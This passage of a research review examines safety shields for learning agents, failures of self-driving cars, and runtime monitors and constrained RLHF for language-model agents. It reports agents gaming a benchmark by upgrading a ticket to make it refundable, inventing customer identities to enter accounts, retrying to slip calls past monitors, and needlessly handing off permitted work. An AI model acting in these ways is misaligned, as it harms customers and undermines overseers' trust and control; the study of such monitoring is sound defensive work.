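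Making the critic deliberately pessimistic helps with some of these gaps. The critic that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use raises the estimated risk of untried actions, but only in states that appear in the agent's records. If the robot had only driven straight in the new aisle, the critic would raise the estimated risk of a sharp turn there. For an aisle the robot had never entered, the training objective includes no such correction, so the estimate depends on how the network happens to generalise.

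Ensembles train several networks and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The shield in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest cost predicted by any critic in an ensemble and compares it with the agent's remaining budget. Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on tasks that differed from the training tasks, with all the networks frozen. Compared with a strong existing method, it matched or lowered average cost on all five benchmarks and earned more reward on four. Their theorem bounds how much safety margin the agent can lose in one step, but the bound includes the errors of the critic and the world model, so they call the margin "a soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate".

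By default, their shield makes a risky action less likely, without forbidding it, by multiplying its weight by e^(−x), where x is the predicted excess over the budget. With a budget of 25 minor contacts, an expected excess of 5 cuts the weight by more than 99%. For the warehouse robot, where a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, an action with a 10% risk of a fall exceeds the limit by only 0.05, so it would keep 95% of its weight. The soft version therefore suits costs that add up gradually better than rare disasters, unless someone rescales the costs.

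The critics in an ensemble can also all be wrong in the same way. If the robot has never fallen in the new aisle, every critic was trained on data without a fall there, so even the highest of their five estimates is near zero. Vignola and colleagues require the agent to satisfy its constraints under every sampled dynamics model, and they prove that it stays safe throughout learning with high probability. The proof relies on regularity conditions on the dynamics, which a practical ensemble of neural networks does not guarantee. They also demonstrated safe exploration on a physical robot.

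Information from outside the agent's own experience, such as the recorded violations in Recovery RL or a separately verified backup controller in the Simplex architecture, can fill gaps that pessimism and ensembles cannot. To record violations, warehouse staff could tether the robot and stage falls at the stairwell before its first trip, though they would have to think of the right accidents. In the estimated and model-free modes of RECREG, the backup policy learns from the same experience as the shield. If that experience contains no falls in one aisle, the shield may fail to call the backup there, and the backup may not be safe if it is called.

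## What has gone wrong when these methods left the laboratory?

In the best-documented failures on public roads, the software mostly did what its designers had specified. The designers had wrongly assumed that the rule covered the situation, that the model predicted it, that the labels were right or that the fallback was safe. Most of these accidents involved more than one of these errors. According to published information, none of the cars described here ran a shield computed from a safety game. But they all combined written responses with perception or prediction that could be wrong, so they depended on the same four assumptions as a shield.

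### Cruise: a fallback chosen on a wrong label

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The car hit her, stopped briefly, and then drove on about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of the accident with many passages blacked out.

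The first impact was probably unavoidable. To miss her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on.

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a prescribed response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it and how severe the impact seemed. Some collisions called for an emergency stop, and others for pulling over into the outermost lane to get the car out of traffic. Just before the car hit the pedestrian, the laser sensors had only her raised leg in view, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore registered a side impact and chose to pull over.

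Even then, the car had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car set off again and reached 12 km/h. The software then detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, treated the mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop.

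The software mislabelled both the location of the impact and the pedestrian, and its fallback was safe only if the location was right. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person by default, so its failure to recognise the pedestrian did not change its response. It had no similarly cautious default for the location of an impact. Assuming a frontal impact whenever the location was in doubt would have kept the car still, but more cars would have blocked traffic after minor bumps.

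The flaw would have been very hard to find by driving. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once every 10 million miles. Cruise responded by updating the collision detector. With the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

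The public knows a fair amount about how this car's written and learned parts worked together. A deep-learning model predicted how other road users would move, and rules written in advance determined how the car responded to a collision. The blacked-out passages hide most of the detail, including much of how the software estimated where an impact had occurred.

### Uber: an unstable label and a planned delay

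On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table, drawn from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the system labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

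| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
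| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the system changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and without that record it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Its model of other people's behaviour made this worse by assuming that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay put. The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if the pedestrian label stayed the same for long enough, and it never gave her that label.

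The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 70 km/h. Its written rules then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

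Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Uber's real fallback was the operator, who spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 16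 km/h in the other three.

The accident involved a bad label, a bad model and a bad fallback. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when a crash is certain. The NTSB describes the written rules down to their numerical thresholds, but it describes perception mainly through its inputs and outputs. Readers can therefore see that the labels were unstable but not why.

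### Waymo: a simple rule that lost to another one

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. A state machine with a few states can check compliance with this rule, yet Waymo's robotaxis broke it repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the early cases to a conflict between two features. One made the cars stop for school buses, and the other kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The conflict arose after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past the extended stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that remaining stopped took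 priority.

In these cases the car had stopped or was stopping for the bus, so it had already recognised it. A shield that enforced the school-bus rule would have kept the car still, whatever the prediction software calculated. The rule failed because it was one consideration among several, and a change elsewhere in the software was enough to make the others outweigh it.

A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed. A shield would not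 have helped, because it would have applied a correct rule to a wrong label. Continuing to wait was a good fallback, but the car acted on the assistant's answer.

In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The article also gives school district counts of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

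The Austin figure is weak evidence about 2026, however. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November 2025, already cited 19 incidents and the school district's request that Waymo stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo reports no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents after the update.

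As with school buses, the ranking of rules and the labelling both matter in construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. It attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

Less is public about Waymo's software than about Cruise's or Uber's. Waymo's software relies heavily on machine learning, but the school-bus recall does not specify whether engineers wrote or trained the new prediction method, or the feature that keeps cars out of the way of priority vehicles. The case shows that a car with learned components can break a simple written rule, but not that a learned component was at fault.

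### Bugs around verified software

Similar failures happen in software with no learned parts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had computer-checked proofs, but the team found 16 bugs over more than eight months of testing and reading code.

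Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the paper's term for the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs assumed things about this layer that were false. One server relied on a single network read to deliver a client's whole request, and crashed when the request arrived in pieces. Another relied on the network never losing or repeating a message, but used a protocol that allows both. A third bug destroyed data because the program erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one. For a shield, these would be errors in the model of the environment.

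Two more bugs were in specifications. One program's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. Its developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. The other specification bug was a check that could never fail. The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could cause a tool to accept an incorrect program.

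The team looked specifically for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none, although comparable unverified systems have many. The proofs therefore seem to have provided the intended guarantees, and the failures were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of what the proofs covered. Engineers can test those lines separately, and a test kit that the team built for this detects 13 of the 16 bugs. However, the sample is small, and all three programs were research prototypes. The team also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere.

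### A model that fails silently

Many of the server bugs announced themselves with a crash. A shield's model can also go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a cleaner mops the floor beside the warehouse stairwell, and the probability that a fast step ends in a fall doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. The shield still allows ten fast steps per trip, because by its own calculation they carry a total risk of 4.9%. The real risk is now

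1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

almost twice the limit.

The robot's model already allows for falls, and only their frequency has changed, so nothing the robot observes contradicts the model. A statistical test that can tell a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk would need about 160 trips on average to detect the change. In the water tank, by contrast, a burst pipe produced an event that the abstraction had ruled out, so an engineer could attach an alarm to it.

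More data from the dry floor can make the problem worse. With five falls in 1,000 fast steps, the upper bound on the risk was 1.16%, which happens to cover the risk on the wet floor too. After 10,000 steps the bound fell to 0.66%, which is below the wet-floor risk. The earlier bound was looser because it was based on less data, and the extra margin protected the shield against a change that nobody had considered.

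A yearly average might not reveal the failure either. If the floor is wet on one day in fifty, the robot falls on 4.98% of trips over the year, which is still within the limit.

The obvious remedy, a moisture sensor and a separate model for wet floors, replaces an assumption about the floor with one about the sensor. The system must also respond correctly to what it detects. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through and slow down for it, but not stop.

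### Where prior knowledge has worked

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is probably the best example of this kind of protection working in service. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. Pilots can fly into the ground when they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or blacked out from a hard turn. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight over Arizona, and the system pulled the diving aircraft up before it reached the ground.

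The system resembles the Simplex architecture, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an escape manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

All four assumptions are unusually easy to meet here. The rule is that the aircraft must not hit the ground, which has almost no exceptions in normal flight. Labelling requires knowing the aircraft's position and the height of the terrain below. The terrain is fixed, so it is predictable. The fallback works from most situations a fighter encounters, provided it starts early enough.

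The model is good because engineers have decades of flight data on how an F-16 responds to its controls. Suppose it is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second. Gravity takes up about 1 g of the 5 g pull, which leaves about 40 m/s² to bend the flight path upwards. The aircraft then follows an arc with a radius of 250² / 40, or about 1,560 metres, and loses about 460 metres of height before it levels out. If the real pull left 10% less, or 36 m/s², the aircraft would lose about 50 metres more. A safety margin can cover an error of that size, whereas the wet floor doubled the risk.

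The designers also had to avoid needless interventions, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore acts only at the last moment, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. It can act this late only because its model is accurate. A less accurate model would need a larger margin and cause more false alarms.

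The narrow rule also limits the system, which doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft and can't apply the same rule during landing. A self-driving car faces a harder version of each of these problems. It must avoid moving vehicles and people with their own intentions, its rules have exceptions, and even pulling over can be the wrong thing to do, as the Cruise case showed.

### Gaps in the public record

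These cases can't show whether written or learned protection fails more often. Textbook shields and policies from constrained reinforcement learning are both rarely deployed, and companies seldom publish enough to show whether a product contains either. The available evidence on learned constraint methods consists almost entirely of violations on simulated benchmarks.

Investigators can also examine written rules more easily than learned components. The NTSB could identify Uber's one-second delay as a design decision and find the reason for it. Investigators cannot get such an explanation from a trained classifier that keeps changing its label. They may therefore name written rules as causes of accidents more often than is warranted.

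What the public learns also depends on who has to report it. NHTSA investigated Cruise after receiving two reports of crashes with pedestrians, under an order that requires companies to report them, and found two more incidents in public reports. Manufacturers submit recall filings themselves. In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise did not say that its car had dragged the pedestrian. It relied on a video to show this, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Near misses may leave no record, and most occasions when a safeguard worked leave none. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of accidents without those records and either the distance driven or the number of decisions made.

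## Can written rules bind an agent that uses software tools?

Written rules can stop a language-model agent from making particular tool calls, however the model behaves. They are much less effective at keeping a whole task safe. Someone also has to turn a company's written policies into rules that a program can check before they can be enforced.

In these agents, a language model reads a request, writes a call to a software tool such as a database lookup, reads the result and writes the next call. Other software runs the calls, so it can check each one first and refuse it. Pausing the agent is also usually harmless, unlike pausing the software that drives a car.

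In most other ways, an agent that uses software tools is harder to constrain than the water-tank agent. The water-tank agent could only open or close a valve, but a tool call can contain any text, including a whole program or an invented account number, so nobody can list the safe actions in advance. Most of the state is also hidden, because the agent sees only what its tools return and what the customer types, not the rest of the database or what the customer will ask for next. The rules start as prose that a company wrote for human staff, who fill the gaps with common sense.

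### Cancelling a flight

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. Under the airline's policy, the agent must first check that none of the flights has departed. It may then cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the customer has insurance.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, turn policies like this into rules about the agent's trace, which is the list of its tool calls with their arguments and results. A language model drafts the rules from the policy and the tools' documentation. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add what is missing. The clause about departed flights becomes

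∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true.

In words, every call c to the cancellation tool needs an earlier call c′ to the tool that checks for departed flights. Both calls must use the same reservation number, rid, and the check must have returned "true", meaning that no flight has departed.

Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition that limits its inputs and a postcondition that describes its output. For example, a payment tool might accept only positive amounts, and the cancellation tool has to return a reservation with the status "cancelled". The contracts are a partial model of the environment because they describe what each tool does but not the database behind it.

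Soteria uses this model to check a plan before the agent calls any tool. The language model writes the plan as a flowchart whose branches depend on tool results. A first attempt might look up the reservation, cancel it if the customer booked no more than 24 hours ago and refuse otherwise. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys every rule. At each step, it tracks which calls the plan has made and what must be true given their postconditions and the branch taken. The example plan fails because it does not check for departed flights before cancelling. Soteria returns the error to the language model, which has up to eight retries to repair the plan. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

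The agent can still depart from its plan, so a runtime monitor also checks every call. Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace, finds no earlier check for departed flights, and blocks the call with a message naming the missing check. The agent runs the check, which returns "true" because no flight has departed, and the monitor then allows the cancellation. If a flight had departed, the check would have returned "false" and the monitor would have kept blocking the cancellation. The agent could then follow its plan's alternative, which here is to tell the customer that it cannot cancel.

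After each call, the monitor compares the result with the postcondition. If the result shows that a supposedly cancelled reservation is still active, the contract is wrong and the proofs about the plan can't be relied on, so Soteria aborts the run. By contrast, the water-tank shield stopped blocking actions once its model had failed.

Soteria also has a stricter mode, which allows only the calls in a fully verified plan. If the customer asks about a second reservation halfway through, this mode blocks the harmless lookup, while the normal mode allows it.

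In the normal mode, no call is allowed to run if it would break a formal rule. This guarantee relies on correct contracts and a complete trace, and it covers the agent's behaviour only if the agent cannot act outside the monitored tools. Such assumptions can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation assuming that its agents were isolated, but the evaluator METR reported in August that they were not.

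### How much Soteria helped

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks with files and documents. Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule, first with only the policy in the prompt and then with Soteria.

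| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 → 62 | 34 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 → 88 | 47 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule in any task. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one rule in 18% of airline tasks, and the other models did so in 36% to 42%.

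The perfect score shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the airline's policy, because He and colleagues scored the agents on the same rules that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The rise in completed tasks is better evidence that the method is useful. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed for a retail exchange and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. In tasks that needed a change, it made the expected one 57% of the time without a safeguard and every time with Soteria's plan.

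Most of the safety gain came from the monitor. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with unverified plans broke rules 13 times. Verifying the plans reduced this to 10, and adding the monitor reduced it to zero. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with this model, from 3 cents without Soteria to about 13 cents with it.

### Who writes the rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write simpler rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent attempts a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, request the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider. In the last case, safety again depends on the model's judgement.

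In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, but the researchers judged 58 of those harmless. The rules did not flag the other 89, and 58 of those did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for.

AgentSpec also eliminated every hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in a set of simulated household tasks. But Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the same test. Household rules that OpenAI's o1 model drafted from a few examples caught only 71% of the hazards in new cases, though about 96% of what they blocked was hazardous.

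He and colleagues compared AgentSpec with Soteria by translating Soteria's rules into AgentSpec's format. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria's agents completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec's completed 48.0%. Soteria was limited to three planning retries in these runs. The confidence intervals overlap, so with a small model, plans may add little to a plain monitor. With Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was much larger, at 88% to 56%, though from a single run. AgentSpec's agents still broke a rule in about 9% of tasks across the five runs, presumably because its format can't express all of Soteria's rules.

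*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates more of the rule-writing by using GPT-4o to extract rules from long policy documents, translate them into temporal logic and refine them. Experts can review the result. Some extracted rules will be wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms, so the system learns a weight θ for each rule. It then compares how well the situation fits the rules with and without the proposed action.

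Suppose cancelling would break one rule and not cancelling would break none. The difference in probability between the two situations is

(e^(−θ) − 1) / (e^(−θ) + 1).

This is −0.76 with a weight of 2. With a weight of 0.2, the drop is just under 0.1, so a user who tolerates a drop of 0.1 would let the cancellation through even though it breaks the rule. So although ShieldAgent uses formal logic, it gives a probabilistic verdict and not a hard guarantee.

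ShieldAgent correctly judged about 91% of recorded runs from web agents under attack and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe runs. In live use, it raised policy compliance among successful tasks from 47% to 65% on a shopping site and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects.

According to Dantas and colleagues, Google's VeriGuard system generates a policy for the agent's behaviour, verifies it offline before the agent starts, and then uses it as a runtime monitor. The guarantee applies only to this finite, fixed policy, so an agent that plans as it goes can reach situations the policy does not cover.

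| System | Who writes the rules | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soteria | A model drafts them and people check them | No call runs if it breaks a formal rule, given correct contracts and a complete trace |
| AgentSpec | Users, or a model for users to approve | The chosen response follows whenever a rule's check detects a problem |
| ShieldAgent | A model extracts them, with optional expert review | No hard guarantee, only a probabilistic verdict |
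| VeriGuard | Software generates a policy and verifies it | The policy meets its formal requirements |

### When a formal rule means something else

A grammatical formula can still be the wrong rule. If the translator left out c′.rid = c.rid from the cancellation rule, for example, the agent could check one reservation for departed flights and cancel another. Dafny would accept such plans, and the monitor would allow them.

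Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often translations go wrong in this way. They had language models translate English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language that automated planners can read. Their program checked whether the objects in each translation could be matched to those in a correct version so that both had the same starting point and goals.

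GPT-4o produced readable PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a problem a planner could solve in 94.4%, but it described the right problem in only 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B, the best model after extra training, reached 34.2%. Testing whether a planner can solve the problem would therefore have missed most of the errors.

These percentages are weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger. The tasks also involved stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting tiles, not safety rules. Some of the mistakes were shallow, such as adding object types that the planning domain did not use. But a wrong formula can pass every automatic check whichever model writes it. Soteria's rules contained errors even after specialists had validated them, working with only a few dozen formulas.

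Some clauses can't be written as formulas. Soteria covers only rules about changes that a program can check from the trace of tool calls. If a policy allows a cancellation because of illness, the monitor can check whether the customer gave illness as the reason, but not whether the customer is ill.

### Safe steps in an unsafe task

In one airline task, an agent without a safeguard had to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one to business class, which made the ticket eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He et al. call the upgrade an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave the agent full marks because the expected cancellation had happened.

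The agent had also skipped the check for departed flights, so Soteria would have blocked the cancellations at first. But none of Soteria's seven formulas on cancelling and changing reservations prevents an agent from upgrading a ticket, looking it up again, checking for departed flights and then cancelling it as a business-class ticket. To prevent this, someone would have to anticipate it and add a rule that the ticket must have been in business class before the customer asked to cancel.

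A permitted step can also leave the agent with no good next step. Suppose a customer wants to change to a flight that needs a new booking. The agent cancels the old booking first, then finds that the customer's card is not in their profile, and the policy forbids paying with any other card. The monitor correctly blocks the payment, but the customer now has no flight. The agent could plan to check the card first, but verification would require this only if a rule or contract excluded half-finished changes.

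An agent can also break a rule by failing to do something. For example, one rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Blocking a single call cannot enforce this, for the same reason that a monitor that can only stop a program cannot make it finish its work. Soteria instead checks that every successful path through the plan includes the read, and looks for unfinished duties at the end.

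An agent that tries again after each block has more chances to get an unsafe call past an imperfect check. If the check has a 94% chance of catching each unsafe call, independently of the others, there is a 46% chance that at least one of ten unsafe calls gets through.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared the safety of steps and tasks on τ-Bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 tasks, three times in each setup. In one setup, a second copy of the same model read the policy rules and could reject each proposed action up to three times. This verifier was a language model with instructions, not a formal monitor. It intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking actions on the retail tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed without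 a violation.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7, 0.0 | 23.3, 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2, 0.0 | 21.5, 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7, 0.7 | 25.3, 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9, 2.6 | 5.5, 2.9 |

The table does not show that enforcement reduces safe success, although Dantas and colleagues list this result under that claim. Safe completion was no higher without the verifier. The agents almost never completed a task safely even without it, and blocking individual actions did not teach them how.

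The main cause was invented information. In one retail task, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but did not want to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the agent got into an account even though the customer had not identified themselves. An audit found made-up or untraceable details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. That is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1%, so that rate probably covers a narrower set of violations than the audit.

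Sah and colleagues propose a program that checks whether each identifier appeared earlier in the session. Soteria has rules of this type, such as one requiring a refund amount to come from an earlier reservation lookup. But the rule has to trace the right information. If it only required the account number to come from a lookup, the agent posing as John Doe would pass, even though it invented the name and postcode it used for that lookup.

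### What blocking costs

Blocking can stop useful work, but the measured losses vary widely. AgentSpec reduced the completion of safe household tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, agents succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no verifier rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of runs with only verifier rejections, and 7.7% of runs with both. Setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without one.

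An agent can avoid some of this loss if each refusal comes with a permitted alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the language model towards a compliant call while the model is still writing it. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria's plans extend the same idea from one call to the rest of the task.

On the file and document tasks, however, the stronger models completed less work with Soteria than without a safeguard. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks without a safeguard, ignoring violations, and 18.6% under Soteria. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the rules prevent. Deleting the wrong file does real damage, but an agent that skips reading a file back may still have written it correctly.

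Another approach accepts some violations in return for flexibility. ProbGuard learns a probabilistic model from recorded runs and uses it to predict violations before they happen. Dantas and colleagues report that, in one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. None of the studies they reviewed compares this approach with strict blocking on the same tasks.

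The evidence behind most of these figures is thin. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of nine main claims in the field and gave seven the lowest rating, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially. These seven include the translation percentages, the τ-Bench result, ProbGuard's early warnings and the perfect compliance of Agent-C and AgentSpec in narrow domains. The other two claims were rated Moderate, but neither is about whether enforcement works. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that language models write grammatically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time. Soteria is not among the 38 studies in the review, but its results would probably rate no higher, since they come from a single team and most of the tasks involved simulated customers.

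## How far do trained-in limits hold in general-purpose models?

Trained-in limits often hold in situations that resemble the training, but nobody can yet predict how well they will hold elsewhere. A trained-in limit exists only as a tendency of the model it is meant to restrain, unlike a rule that a separate program enforces on tool calls. Its advantage is that it can cover cases nobody has written a rule for. For example, a model that has learned not to exploit loopholes might refuse to upgrade a ticket just to make it refundable.

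### A cost signal for text

Developers commonly adapt language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. If a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer to a dangerous question can still score well.

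In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) use two scores instead. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model R, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model C. The language model is then trained on the same kind of constrained problem as the robots, with a Lagrange multiplier λ as the adjustable penalty on cost.

The cost model needs a zero point, so that a response can count as safe or unsafe and not just as safer than another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that a label of "safe" or "unsafe" works like a comparison with an imaginary reference response. If the reference has a cost of 0, the standard statistical model of such comparisons gives, for a response y to a prompt x,

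P(people label y unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C(x, y))).

A response with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labeled "unsafe", and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance.

These costs can be negative, unlike those in the robot benchmarks, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones, which weakens the constraint. A model could give 80 responses with a cost of −1 and 20 with a cost of 4 and still meet a limit of zero, although people would almost certainly call those 20 unsafe.

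The cost model can also be wrong. Training favors responses with high reward and low estimated cost, so it tends to reinforce those whose harm the cost model underestimates.

### Later versions

Chittepu and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. Their version requires the average cost to stay under the limit with high confidence. This accounts for sampling error, much as an interval around an observed fall rate does for a shield. But the constraint applies to the learned cost, so a harmful response counts as harmless under the guarantee if the cost model rates it as harmless.

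Other researchers have changed what the constraint measures or how training enforces it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. LARA is therefore somewhat like a learned shield, and it depends just as much on the quality of its estimates.

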